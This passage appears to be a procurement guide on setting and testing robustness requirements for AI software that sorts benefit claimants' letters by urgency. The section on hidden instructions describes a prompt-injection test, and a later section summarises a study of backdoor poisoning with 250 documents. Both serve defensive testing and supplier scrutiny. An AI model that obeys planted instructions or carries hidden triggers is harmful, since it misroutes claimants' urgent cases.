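The agency can also use the attributes to plan its test set. Four languages, two scan qualities, typed or handwritten text, and urgent or ordinary content make 32 kinds of letter, and the agency can check that it has some of each. This is much harder in aviation. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, studied software that tells pilots how to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divided the difference in altitude into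 100 steps, the vertical speed of each aircraft into 32, and the time until the aircraft are closest into 60. That makes more than six million combinations, not counting the advice the pilot had just received. They removed about 60 per cent of the set because those combinations could not matter, such as a large difference in altitude a few seconds before the aircraft pass.

Stefani and colleagues measure coverage as the number of combinations tested divided by the number that need testing, and they require the result to be 1. One test case is enough to cover a combination. They note that full coverage is needed to show that a system behaves correctly but does not guarantee that it will. The agency could test all 32 kinds of letter and find that the software gets half the letters of one kind wrong.

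### Choosing the metrics

The usual measure of robustness to a disturbance such as poor scanning is the performance drop:

*drop = score on clean inputs − score on disturbed inputs*

Under ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, ISO's draft standard on statistical testing, a system counts as robust to a disturbance if the disturbance lowers its performance by less than a threshold fixed before the test. The agency can measure this drop by scanning each test letter twice, once properly and once crookedly at low resolution. ISO calls two such inputs a minimal pair because they differ only in the disturbance. If the agency compared good scans from one office with bad scans from another, it could not tell whether the scanning or the letters caused the difference in performance.

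A limit on how far accuracy may drop between clean and poor scans can reject the better product. Suppose one system gets 96 per cent of clean scans and 93 per cent of poor scans right, and another gets 99 and 95. The second is better on both, but its accuracy drops by 4 points, so it fails a 3-point limit that the first meets. The agency can avoid this by also accepting any system that gets at least 92 per cent of poor scans right, which is 3 points below the 95 per cent it requires on clean ones. It should still ask for the size of the drop, because a large one suggests that the system may do much worse on scans slightly poorer than those in the test.

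Like the speech recogniser that fails one dialect, software can score well overall and still serve one group badly, so the language requirement uses worst-group performance:

*worst-group score = the lowest score among all the groups*

If the software is correct on 97 per cent of letters in each of three languages and 60 per cent in the fourth, its worst-group score is 60 per cent, no matter how few letters arrive in the fourth language. The agency has to list the groups in advance, because a supplier that chooses them afterwards could merge Arabic and Vietnamese into "other languages".

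For deliberate interference, the standard measure is the attack success rate:

*attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attempted attacks*

A close equivalent in ISO's draft is the share of inputs that a system misclassifies when an attacker may change each one by up to a fixed amount. Without such a limit the rate means little, since an attacker who can rewrite a whole letter will always succeed. The requirement should also state how many attempts the attacker gets, because an attack that works one time in ten has a 65 per cent chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts.

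Local robustness is a stricter idea. A system is locally robust at an input *x* if its output stays the same for every input within a distance ε (epsilon) of *x*:

*f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose distance from x is at most ε*

Here *f(x)* is the system's output for *x*. For a scan, the distance could be the largest change in the brightness of any pixel. With ε set to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, the software must give the same answer for every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 2. Nobody could test that many images one by one, so the property needs a mathematical proof. The proof covers only one letter and does not show that the answer is right, so software that wrongly classifies an eviction notice as routine may still be locally robust.

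### What the ISO/IEC 24029 series offers

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is the main set of international standards on testing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO, 2021) is a technical report that gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods.

Part 2, the 2023 standard that contains the face-capture example, covers formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a property holds. An engineer first describes the network as a mathematical function, then states the requirement in the same terms, for example that a picture of a car stays classified as a car when rotated by up to 5 degrees. A program then finds a proof, finds a counterexample or reaches no conclusion. ISO acknowledges that the methods can be hard to apply to large networks. They work best for small networks whose inputs have a clear physical meaning. In collision avoidance, engineers can define properties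 that hold for all valid inputs, because altitude and speed have known ranges.

Part 3 covers statistical methods, which estimate robustness from samples but do not prove it. Besides the performance drop, it describes tests that apply one disturbance to many inputs and count how often the system fails. It also requires testers to evaluate meaningful combinations of disturbances, such as a scan that is both crooked and stained. One of its more technical methods estimates how small a change could alter the output, and another estimates how complicated the network's outputs are. Both should be used only to compare models, so a tender should not set a pass mark for either.

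Part 3 is still a draft. ISO's catalogue page lists it as under development with voting closed, and StandICT.eu's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 AI* still listed it as a draft in September 2026.

The series fits language models poorly, mainly because it depends on the idea of a small change. Slightly changing a pixel's brightness leaves a picture looking the same, but changing one letter turns "I have not lost my home" into "I have now lost my home", and the software should respond very differently. Two sentences can also mean the same thing without sharing a word. Part 2 notes that the number of valid English sentences is infinite, although a tester can limit their length. Language models are also far larger than the networks for which proofs are practical. Some of the attack methods in part 3 need access to a model's inner workings, which the buyer of a commercial model rarely gets.

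A language model may also word its answer differently each time, even for identical input, so a test for unchanged output would fail a model whose answers were all correct. This matters less when the model only has to choose between "urgent" and "not urgent", and some of the simpler tests in part 3 then work well. One swaps neighbouring characters to imitate typing errors, and another adds a random web address to the end of a text. In both, the tester checks whether the answer changes.

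### Measures for language models and agents

If a bidder offers the agency a language model, three more measures matter: whether the model gives the same answer when the wording of a prompt changes, whether it succeeds every time it repeats a task, and how often it follows hidden instructions.

#### Agreement across wordings

Claimants can describe the same problem in different words, such as "I am being evicted on Friday" and "my landlord is putting me out at the end of the week". *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) gave 13 language models reworded versions of factual and mathematical questions from four benchmarks. Average accuracy usually changed little, but for many questions the models switched between right and wrong answers depending on the wording, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23 per cent.

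The two findings are compatible because errors can cancel out. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 letters right in their original wording and 95 right when reworded. If the five mistakes fall on different letters each time, ten claimants have had their letters treated differently because of phrasing, and the performance drop is zero. The agency should therefore count agreement letter by letter:

*agreement = letters with the same answer in every wording ÷ all letters*

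Agreement alone is not enough, since a model that never flags anything gives the same answer every time. *RoParQ* (2025) measures consistency differently, as the standard deviation of accuracy across three wordings of each question. That is useful for research, but a contract manager can more easily enforce a limit on the share of letters whose answer changes.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide average accuracy after a disturbance by average accuracy before it, and cap the result at 1. They do this separately for reworded instructions, for changes in the environment such as reordered data fields, and for faults such as a tool that fails to respond. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that this older model scored 1.000 for faults, 0.894 for changes in the environment and 0.872 for rewording on airline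 customer service tasks. A buyer can learn little from its combined robustness score of 0.92 about how it copes with unusual phrasing, which is a good reason to name each disturbance in the requirement and give it its own threshold.

The size of the fall that a ratio represents also depends on the system's starting score. That model completed 60.3 per cent of the tasks, so a ratio of 0.872 means a fall of roughly 8 percentage points. For a system that starts at 95 per cent, the same ratio would mean a fall of about 12 points. A contract that states the fall in percentage points avoids this confusion.

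#### Success on all of k runs

Language models can give different results on identical input, and an AI agent that takes many steps has many chances to go wrong. The relevant measure is pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the share of tasks that an agent completes in all *k* attempts. Sierra, which makes AI agents for customer service, introduced it with the τ-bench benchmark. Suppliers may instead quote pass@k, which is easily confused with pass^k but requires only one success in *k* attempts. If an agent succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, its pass@5 is 97 per cent and its pass^5 is 3 per cent.

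Thinkingbox, a benchmark from Microsoft, shows how large the gap can be between completing a task once and completing it every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes the benchmark, in which agents carry out business workflows on invented records. A task counts as complete only if the records end up in the right state and the agent followed the rules and changed nothing it should have left alone. The designers removed tasks with ambiguous goals or broken tools, so an agent should not fail because the task was impossible. Each agent attempts each of the 507 workflows 20 times. According to LayerLens' *The test your agent never took*, the strongest model completed 65.36 per cent of tasks on a single attempt but only 25.25 per cent on all 20.

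The result is less bleak than it looks, because the agent's failures must be concentrated in certain workflows. If every workflow had the same 65 per cent chance of success on each attempt, the agent would have completed almost none of them 20 times in a row, but it completed about a quarter of them every time. Rabanser and colleagues point out that if an agent always fails on the same tasks, an organisation can give those tasks to people, which it cannot do if the failures are scattered at random. A buyer should therefore ask for results for each task as well as the total.

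Rabanser and colleagues also tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only modestly over 18 months of releases, while accuracy rose steadily. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a new model is more consistent because its supplier claims it is more accurate.

The contract has to state *k*, because the measure gets stricter as *k* grows. Software that succeeds at a task 95 per cent of the time has a 77 per cent chance of succeeding five times in a row and a 36 per cent chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. For the letters, five runs would probably be enough to find the ones on which the software gives inconsistent results, but an agent that makes payments should be tested with more runs.

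#### Resistance to hidden instructions

Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left out attacks, so a high score on their measures doesn't show whether a model resists hidden instructions. The agency needs a separate test for this, because claimants have a reason to want their letters flagged as urgent. A tester could take ordinary letters that the model handles correctly, add a line in tiny print telling the model to flag the letter, and count how many flags change. Comparing the results for each letter with and without the line separates successful attacks from ordinary mistakes.

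The result holds only for the attacks tested, and a more cleverly worded attack may succeed more often. The tolerable attack success rate depends on what the system can do. A false flag on a letter wastes a few minutes of a caseworker's time, but an agent that can approve payments needs limits on its powers as well as a low attack success rate.

The agency could add these limits for any bid based on a language model. The figures are illustrative, and a short trial would show whether they are realistic.

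| Measure | How to calculate it | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across wordings | Letters with the same answer in five wordings ÷ all letters | At least 95 per cent |
| Success on all of *k* runs | Letters classified correctly in all five runs ÷ all letters | At least 93 per cent |
| Attack success rate | Ordinary letters flagged after adding a hidden instruction ÷ ordinary letters tested | At most 5 per cent |

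Caseworkers should check the reworded letters before the test, because careless rewording can change how urgent a letter is.

### Repairing the draft

The agency's second draft uses the managers' figures: 95 per cent accuracy on clean scans, a drop of at most 3 points on poor scans, and at least 90 per cent in every language group. This is much better than "robust", but useless software that never flags a letter as urgent could still meet all three thresholds. If 5 letters in 100 are urgent, such software is right about 95 per cent of clean scans, and its accuracy does not drop on poor scans. If urgent letters are equally rare in every language, it also scores 95 per cent in each group.

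The simplest fix is a test set in which half the letters are urgent, in every language and at each scan quality. Software that never flags anything would then score 50 per cent. The agency must also define the right answer, for example by having two caseworkers label each letter separately and a third settle disagreements.

The remaining part is the confidence level. Software that is right 94 per cent of the time may score 96 on a lucky set of letters. At a confidence level of 95 per cent, a system whose true accuracy is below the threshold has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. The agency calculates a lower bound on the true accuracy from the test result and compares it with the threshold. A supplier therefore has to score above the 95 per cent threshold to pass, though the required margin shrinks as the number of test letters grows. Published scores are unlikely to include this kind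 of calculation. LayerLens cites a review of 445 benchmarks for language models in which only 16 per cent used any statistical test.

The repaired requirement reads as follows:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Operating envelope | The system classifies every letter inside the envelope as urgent or not urgent, and refers every other document to staff. |
| Named disturbances | Low resolution, tilt and marks on the page, singly and together, within the limits for poor scans. |
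| Metric | Accuracy is the share of letters on which the system agrees with the caseworkers' label, in test sets where half the letters are urgent. Referring a letter inside the envelope to staff counts as an error. |
| Thresholds | Clean scans: at least 95 per cent. Poor scans: at most 3 points below the system's score on clean scans, or at least 92 per cent. Every language group: at least 90 per cent, with clean and poor scans in the proportions in which the agency receives them. |
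| Confidence level | 95 per cent for each threshold. |

The rule on referrals stops a supplier from protecting its score by sending every difficult scan to staff, who would then do the work the agency had paid to avoid. An agency with spare staff might instead allow a fixed number of referrals, which rewards a system for flagging uncertain results.

Even this version leaves gaps. If a fifth of Arabic letters arrive as poor scans, the software could get 94 per cent of the clean ones and only 74 per cent of the poor ones right and still reach 90 per cent for Arabic. Setting a threshold for each combination of language and scan quality would prevent this but require many more test letters. The agency should at least ask for all eight scores. The requirement also treats missed urgent letters and false alarms alike. A system could miss one urgent letter in ten, raise no false alarms and score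 95 per cent. An agency that considers a missed eviction notice worse than a false alarm should set a separate limit on missed letters.

### Weighing robustness against accuracy and cost

A robustness requirement can lead an agency to buy the system that makes more mistakes overall. Suppose one bidder's software is right on 98 per cent of clean scans and 91 per cent of poor ones, while another's is right on 96 per cent and 94 per cent. If four letters in five arrive as clean scans, the first system's overall accuracy is 96.6 per cent and the second's is 95.6 per cent. If the first fails the requirement because of its results on poor scans and the agency buys the second, it will get about 100 more errors in every 10,000 letters.

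This can still be the right choice. Some claimants have only an old phone or a library fax machine, so poor scans are unlikely to be spread evenly, and the first bidder's errors would fall repeatedly on the same people. But the agency should work out the figures before it sets the limit. If it receives hardly any poor scans, it may do better to buy the more accurate system and have staff read the poor scans.

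Thresholds also affect the agency's workload. If 500 of 10,000 letters are urgent, software that correctly classifies 95 per cent of urgent letters and 95 per cent of ordinary ones flags 475 of each, so half of the flags are false. That may be fine if a caseworker needs a minute to check each one. If the agency wants fewer false flags, it needs a stricter limit on them, but a supplier may meet that limit by missing more urgent letters.

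Testing also costs money. Thinkingbox runs each of its 507 workflows 20 times, which takes 10,140 runs per agent. Each additional threshold needs enough letters to support a conclusion. Because a system must meet every threshold, adding more raises the chance that a good product fails through bad luck, without making it easier for a bad one to pass. Suppliers may charge for that risk or decide not to bid. An agency should therefore set thresholds only where missing them corresponds to a real harm, and ask for the other measurements as information.

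### Preventing suppliers from tuning to the test

A supplier that knows exactly which letters the agency will use can tune the software to them. Published benchmarks raise a similar concern. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that most of the models it tested scored lower on reworded versions of well-known benchmark questions than on the originals. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two small models lost 6 to 10 points when another model reworded the questions.

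The models may have learned the published questions during training, but rewording may also have made some questions harder to understand. If memorisation were the main cause, the effect should be stronger for older benchmarks, which have been public for longer. The results showed this trend, but it was not statistically significant. In either case, a buyer should not assume that a score on published questions will hold for new ones.

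The contract should therefore name the disturbances, their limits, the metrics and the thresholds, so that suppliers know what they have to achieve. The agency can give bidders sample letters to show the format, but it should keep the test letters private and use new ones each time. The agency wants suppliers to prepare by training their software on thousands of poor scans from many different machines.

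Varying the severity also helps. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tests agents at several levels of rewording and simulated tool failure. The agency could likewise choose resolutions at random between 100 and 299 dots per inch, so that a supplier gains nothing by preparing only for 150.

A list of named disturbances can be too narrow. A supplier might prepare for tilt and low resolution but not for letters folded so often that the creases run through the text. Part of the test set should therefore be a random selection of real letters from within the operating envelope, with whatever faults they have. The contract should state that this selection counts towards the thresholds, or the supplier may object to any fault not on the list.

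## Asking for evidence about data, training and subcontractors

Testing the finished letter-reading software reveals only part of how the supplier built it. The supplier may have trained it on letters that predate a benefit reform, or on labels that a contractor assigned in a hurry. If the agency knows this before it signs the contract, it can test for these weaknesses more thoroughly or choose another bidder. To find out, it has to ask the supplier for evidence and check some of it.

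### Why the origin of the data matters

A few malicious documents can do harm far out of proportion to their share of a model's training data. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether larger models are harder to poison. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, so poisoning a larger model, which trains on more text, would take many more documents.

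In the experiments, however, the same 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The team found the same pattern when fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they increased the Llama model's clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The poisoned model did about as well on standard tests of ability as one trained on clean data. This matters to the benefits agency because its supplier may fine-tune a model on letters that strangers wrote and temporary staff labelled.

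The study doesn't show that any commercial model is poisoned. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the hidden behaviour survives the further training that developers normally do before release, and in one experiment extra training on clean text gradually weakened it. They also tested only a few simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German. But a supplier can no longer dismiss concerns about a doubtful source by saying that it makes up a tiny fraction of the data.

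### What to ask, and how to check the answers

Suppliers often answer such questions vaguely. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 disclosure forms that suppliers completed for US local governments. In the table below, the weak answers in quotation marks come from those forms, and the others are invented.

| Subject | Document that shows it | Weak answer | How to check |
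|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources and dates | Dataset documentation listing each source, the collection period and the right to use it | "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet" | Pick two sources and ask for the licences or collection records |
| Coverage of the operating envelope | Number of examples of each kind of letter | "tens of thousands of images" | Inspect a random sample and count |
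| Labelling quality | Instructions to labellers, and how often they disagreed | Experts labelled the data | Have caseworkers relabel a random sample |
| Known gaps | List of limitations, with error rates | Results "totally depend on the use case" | Ask existing customers what goes wrong |
| Checks for tampering | Record of who could alter the data, and what the supplier screened for | We use only trusted sources | Have the supplier trace a few examples back to their source |
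| Training changes | Version history that names the base model and each later round of training | We improve the model continuously | Compare the history with the version on offer |
| Earlier test results | Full report giving the data, metric, version and date | "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" | Ask for the result on each test item and rerun some |

The coverage question works best if the agency sends bidders its own list of 32 kinds of letter and asks how many of each are in their training data. A supplier with 50,000 training letters may have only 40 handwritten ones in Vietnamese. The software might still read such letters well because it learned from similar ones, so a low count is a reason to test that kind of letter more heavily rather than reject the bid.

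Labels matter in test data as well as in training data. If 10 per cent of a supplier's test letters are mislabelled, perfect software will score only 90 per cent. Software that scores 95 per cent on the same test must be repeating at least half of the labellers' mistakes. The agency can check for mislabelled letters with little effort by asking two caseworkers to relabel 200 of them without seeing the original labels.

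The agency should be careful not to penalize bidders for disclosing known gaps. One city privacy specialist told Kuehnert and colleagues that a supplier had given a frank, imperfect answer because it knew the question "wasn't a 'gotcha'". If an agency marks down the only bidder that admits to trouble with faxes, the others will learn not to disclose their own problems. The agency should treat a specific, measured weakness as better evidence than a claim to have none.

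Accuracy tests can miss a hidden trigger, so good scores don't rule out tampering. The supplier should be able to show who could add or change training examples and how it screened material from outside. It should also keep a hash of each version of the dataset, a short code computed from the data that changes if anyone alters them. A matching hash shows that the data have stayed the same since the supplier recorded it, but not that they were clean at the time. The agency should also ask whether the supplier could remove a compromised source and retrain the model.

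The software may have been trained on letters used in earlier tests. A supplier that split its letters at random may have put one letter from a claimant in the training set and another in the test set. The agency should ask how the supplier kept the sets separate, and give little weight to a test score if nobody knows.

A small office can't check all seven subjects in depth, so it should ask about all of them and then check the two or three that matter most to its users. The answers should also affect the contract. Under the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan*, state agencies question suppliers about training data, testing and security during procurement and use the results to set contract terms. The benefits agency could also attach the answers to the contract and have the supplier warrant that they are true.

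### The documents suppliers offer

Dataset documentation, sometimes called a datasheet, describes where data came from, how people collected and labelled it, and what uses it suits. A model card gives similar information about a single model, including its test results and limits, and a system card covers the whole product. The agency needs a system card because its software may combine a program that turns scans into text with a language model that judges urgency, and the language model's card won't cover errors in converting the scans. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (2024), from CETaS, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, includes a system card template for products bought from outside suppliers.

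#### Component inventories

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of the models, datasets and software in a product. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum contents in seven clusters covering the inventory itself, the system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance indicators. For each dataset, the inventory should give the origin, collection method, cleaning and labelling steps, and a hash. For each model, it should identify the earlier model it was derived from. The list is voluntary, and the group acknowledges that an inventory alone doesn't secure a supply chain.

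Such an inventory is most useful when something goes wrong elsewhere, for example when researchers discover that a public dataset was poisoned. An agency with good inventories can then find out within minutes which of its products used that dataset. The G7 list has no separate entries for the period the data cover, the accuracy of the labels or the number of examples of each kind. These help in judging robustness, so the agency should ask for them as well. The list also allows suppliers to enter "unknown" for some items, such as a model's hash when they have no access to the file. An honest "unknown" is useful because the agency then knows where to look for other evidence.

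An inventory can look complete but contain very little information. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to generate inventories for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Every inventory had all the required structural fields, yet the average completeness score was 54 out of 100. Only 39 per cent named any dataset and only 17 per cent gave technical limitations. Almost all had something in the description field, but only 211 (0.22 per cent) had more than placeholder text there.

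Some of these gaps may be errors by the tool. It found no statement of intended use in any of the 97,940 cases, which is hard to believe of so many models. The models in the sample were also shared freely, and their publishers have no obligation to users. A paying customer can expect more, but should still read the entries instead of counting them.

#### The AI FactSheet

Kuehnert and colleagues studied the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, a form that the coalition compares to the "nutrition facts" on food.

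The form has 23 open questions, and suppliers usually complete it before or during a purchase. The GovAI Coalition (2025), which the City of San José founded in 2023, counted more than 850 member agencies in August 2025, so many suppliers to US local government will already have a completed copy.

The form includes questions about what data the supplier used for training and testing, under what conditions the system performs poorly, and whether customers can stay on an older model after an update. Its question headed "Robustness" covers only how the system handles outliers and whether staff corrections feed back into it. The form has no questions about labelling quality, the age of the data or tampering, so an agency that uses it should add them.

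Kuehnert and colleagues scored the 39 completed forms on a three-point scale and interviewed 19 suppliers and officials. Suppliers explained well what their products were for, and 16 forms got the top score on uses and limits, but 22 got the lowest score on training data. One of the better answers on training data described "historical project files" from city permit departments but did not identify the cities. Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a metric such as accuracy without giving a number.

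The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry, and several suppliers said they used the forms to attract customers. They might disclose more in a confidential bid. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the form to start a conversation and relying on audits, pilots and tests for the evaluation. That seems right, so an agency should respond to a vague answer with a follow-up question, to be answered by a deadline before the contract is awarded.

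### When the supplier built on someone else's model

Many suppliers can't answer questions about training because another company did most of it. The benefits agency's supplier may have fine-tuned a commercial language model whose developer has never told it what the original training data were. Suppliers in this position told Kuehnert and colleagues that they were willing to disclose this information but unable to. The agency should still expect full answers about everything the supplier did itself, including its choice of model, its fine-tuning data and its tests. For the rest, the agency has four options.

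**Flow-down** makes the developer's duties enforceable, at least by the main contractor. It works best for future conduct, such as giving notice of changes or keeping records. It can't produce records that nobody kept, and a large developer may refuse to change its standard terms for one customer. An existing clause may also not cover the developer. GSA's, for example, covers only subcontractors that handle government data.

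Evidence from the developer costs an agency little to obtain, but its quality varies widely. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers' transparency on a 100-point scale and gave IBM 95 and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The average fell from 58 to about 41 in a year, although part of the drop may reflect new criteria and newly added companies. Training data was among the subjects developers disclosed least about, and none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its models. Developers that sell mainly to businesses were more open, so an agency that asks for evidence early may persuade bidders to build on a better-documented model.

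Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects the public reports behind the index, including six that researchers compiled because the companies had not submitted their own. The reports describe particular models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, so an agency buying a product built on a newer model needs newer evidence.

The training data summaries that developers must publish by law give the agency a little more evidence. California's AB 2013 has required high-level summaries from developers of generative AI since January 2026, and the EU's AI Act contains a similar duty. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, found the early summaries vague. OpenAI's summary lists public internet sources, licensed data, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, which would describe almost any large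 language model's training data. Orr argues that even a fuller list would leave out why developers made their choices. This matters to the agency because a developer could list all its sources without revealing that it had discarded blurry scans as noise.

The California law may also apply to the supplier, because it covers companies that substantially modify or fine-tune a model (Sharron, Agarwal and Fattal, 2026, *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*). In the EU, the provider of a high-risk system will be responsible for its data under Article 10 of the AI Act, so referring the buyer to the model's developer will be a poor answer there too.

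Without the developer's help, an independent tester with access to the product can measure how it handles faxes, Vietnamese handwriting or hidden instructions, whatever data the model was trained on. Testing is therefore a good substitute for missing evidence about what the training data covers, but not for missing evidence about tampering.

The remaining option is refusal, and the agency should decide in advance when to use it, based on how much damage an undetected fault could do. If the software only changes the order in which staff read letters, and staff read every letter within two days, the agency can reasonably accept a model of uncertain origin after thorough testing. If an AI agent can approve payments without review and the bid offers no evidence about tampering, the agency should limit the agent's powers or reject the bid. Refusing every model with undocumented training data would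 rule out most commercial language models, so few agencies could apply that rule to all their purchases.

For the letter software, the best combination is whatever evidence the developer will provide, an independent test of what that evidence doesn't cover, and flow-down terms that require subcontractors to give notice of changes.

### Trade secrets and confidential inspection

Suppliers often reply that their data and methods are trade secrets. The objection has some merit, because a competitor could copy a supplier's way of preparing training data. One supplier told Kuehnert and colleagues that "everything's FOIAed", meaning that rivals can use public records requests to obtain what it tells an agency. The risk is greatest for small companies, which may have no legal staff to contest a request.

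xAI's challenge to AB 2013 is the largest test of the objection so far. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). On 5 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the court found the trade-secret claim too abstract. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that the judge decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that the law is constitutional. xAI's appeal was still pending in late October.

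Whatever the appeal court decides, its ruling will be about a duty to publish. An agency that asks for evidence in a tender doesn't force suppliers to disclose it, because they can decline to bid. The agency also doesn't need the evidence to be published, because suppliers can let it inspect the evidence privately. A trade secret generally keeps its legal protection when the owner shares it under a duty of confidence.

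The agency could send an inspector to the supplier's office to view a random sample of training letters, the labelling instructions and the full test reports. The inspector would take no copies and would write a short report on coverage, label errors and gaps. If the supplier doesn't trust the agency's staff, both sides can agree on an outside expert. The agency's lawyers should first check what public records law requires, because a promise of secrecy doesn't protect the supplier if the law overrides it.

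Confidential inspection keeps the findings from everyone else. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting the California law, argues that the public needs to know more about how companies build these systems. Claimants whose letters the software misreads can't challenge evidence they never see, and the next agency has to repeat the inspection. The first agency can reduce these problems by agreeing with the supplier, before it awards the contract, that it may publish the inspector's conclusions, such as the languages the data cover and the known weaknesses, while the supplier's methods stay private.

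The agency should also make suppliers say exactly what is secret. A fine-tuning method may well be, but a competitor would probably gain little from learning that the supplier had only 40 handwritten letters in Vietnamese. If a supplier won't let the agency inspect such basic facts even in private, the agency should treat the evidence as missing, and test the product more heavily or reject the bid.

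## Comparing bids and running the acceptance test

Once the benefits agency has the bidders' evidence, it has to choose a product and then check that the one it receives reads letters as well as the contract requires. The agency should use different letters for the comparison and the acceptance test, because the winning product has often had some luck with the letters in the comparison, so its score is likely to be a little too high.

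### The six processes in IEEE 3119

IEEE (2025) published IEEE 3119-2025, its standard for buying AI and automated decision systems, on 23 May 2025. It covers public bodies that buy commercial products, but gives no specific guidance on systems an agency builds itself or develops with a supplier. IEEE's *Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement* lists the standard's six processes as problem definition, solicitation preparation, vendor evaluation, solution evaluation, contract negotiation and contract monitoring. An agency that follows these processes still has to set its own robustness limits.

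During problem definition, the agency should measure how well its staff sort letters now, because a 95 per cent threshold is no improvement if caseworkers already manage 97. It should also decide what the system must not do. Cari Miller, who worked on the standard, gave an example in a podcast from NASPO (2025), the association of US state procurement officials. A local government mounted AI on refuse trucks to find potholes, but the system also began reporting homeless encampments, which nobody had intended.

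When preparing the solicitation, the agency should turn the operating envelope, disturbances and thresholds into requirements and tell bidders how it will test for them. It should also ask at this stage for test access to the installed product.

Under the standard, the agency evaluates the vendor and the product separately. It looks at the vendor's records, staff and past releases, and at the product's results on the agency's own letters. If it gave one mark for both, a well-run company could make up for poor software with good paperwork. *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement*, from ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria, also treats costs as a separate evaluation.

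During contract negotiation, the agency adds the pass rule, the remedy if the product fails and a limit on retests. During contract monitoring, it will compare later results with those of the acceptance test, so it has to keep the original results and enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. IEEE's training course on the standard includes 26 tools, among them scoring rubrics for vendors and risk registers. These tools could save a small office time, but the office will still need test results to put into them.

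### Minimum thresholds and scored points

Many tenders award points for price, features and quality, and the highest total wins. This can go badly wrong with robustness. Suppose the agency gives up to 40 points for price and 30 for accuracy on poor scans, and two bids are equal on everything else:

| | Accuracy on poor scans | Accuracy points | Price | Price points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
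| Bid A | 94% | 28.2 | $460,000 | 34.8 | 63.0 |
| Bid B | 80% | 24.0 | $400,000 | 40.0 | 64.0 |

Bid B wins, although its software gets one poor scan in five wrong. Requiring at least 92 per cent accuracy would exclude the bid, whatever its price.

Thresholds also have drawbacks, because a bid at 92 per cent counts the same as one at 98, and a limit set too high may leave the agency with no bids. The best arrangement is a threshold for any failure that would harm claimants, plus points for performance above it. The points should start at the threshold, so that 92 per cent earns none and 98 per cent earns all 30. Virginia IT Agency's *Develop requirements* tells buyers to define each criterion clearly and write a scoring plan that explains exactly what the scores mean. "Good robustness: 4 out of 5" would not meet that advice, because two evaluators could interpret it differently.

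The agency should run all the bidders' products on the same letters. To compare two products, it can ignore the letters that both get right or both get wrong. Suppose that leaves 16 letters, of which the first product gets 12 right and the second gets 4. If the products were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the first would occur about 4 per cent of the time, so the agency has fairly good evidence that the first is better. A split of 9 to 7 would be almost no evidence of a difference, and the agency should then choose on price.

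A small bidding test can also exclude a good product by chance. Software that is right on 95 per cent of poor scans will score below 92 per cent on a sample of 100 about one time in sixteen. The agency should therefore exclude only bids clearly below the threshold, and use the acceptance test to decide whether a product meets it.

### When a paid trial is worth its cost

NCMA's *Practical Advice for Acquiring Artificial Intelligence*, from an association of contract managers, recommends "try before you buy" methods as a way to avoid investing in costly systems that don't work. Whether the agency should pay for a trial depends on how likely the trial is to change its decision:

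*expected saving = chance the product is unsuitable × chance the trial reveals it × loss avoided*

If the agency sees a 20 per cent chance that the product won't cope with its mail, expects a trial to reveal this three times in four, and would lose $300,000 by finding out later, the trial's expected saving is $45,000. The trial is then worth paying for at $30,000 but not at $60,000. The loss is smaller if the agency can reject the product at acceptance without paying, since it then loses mainly time and the cost of a new tender.

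A trial is therefore most useful for finding problems that an acceptance test on stored letters would miss, such as caseworkers who stop reading unflagged mail. It is also useful when the agency does not know what thresholds are realistic. If the tool is cheap and the agency can cancel monthly, the first month of use can serve as the trial.

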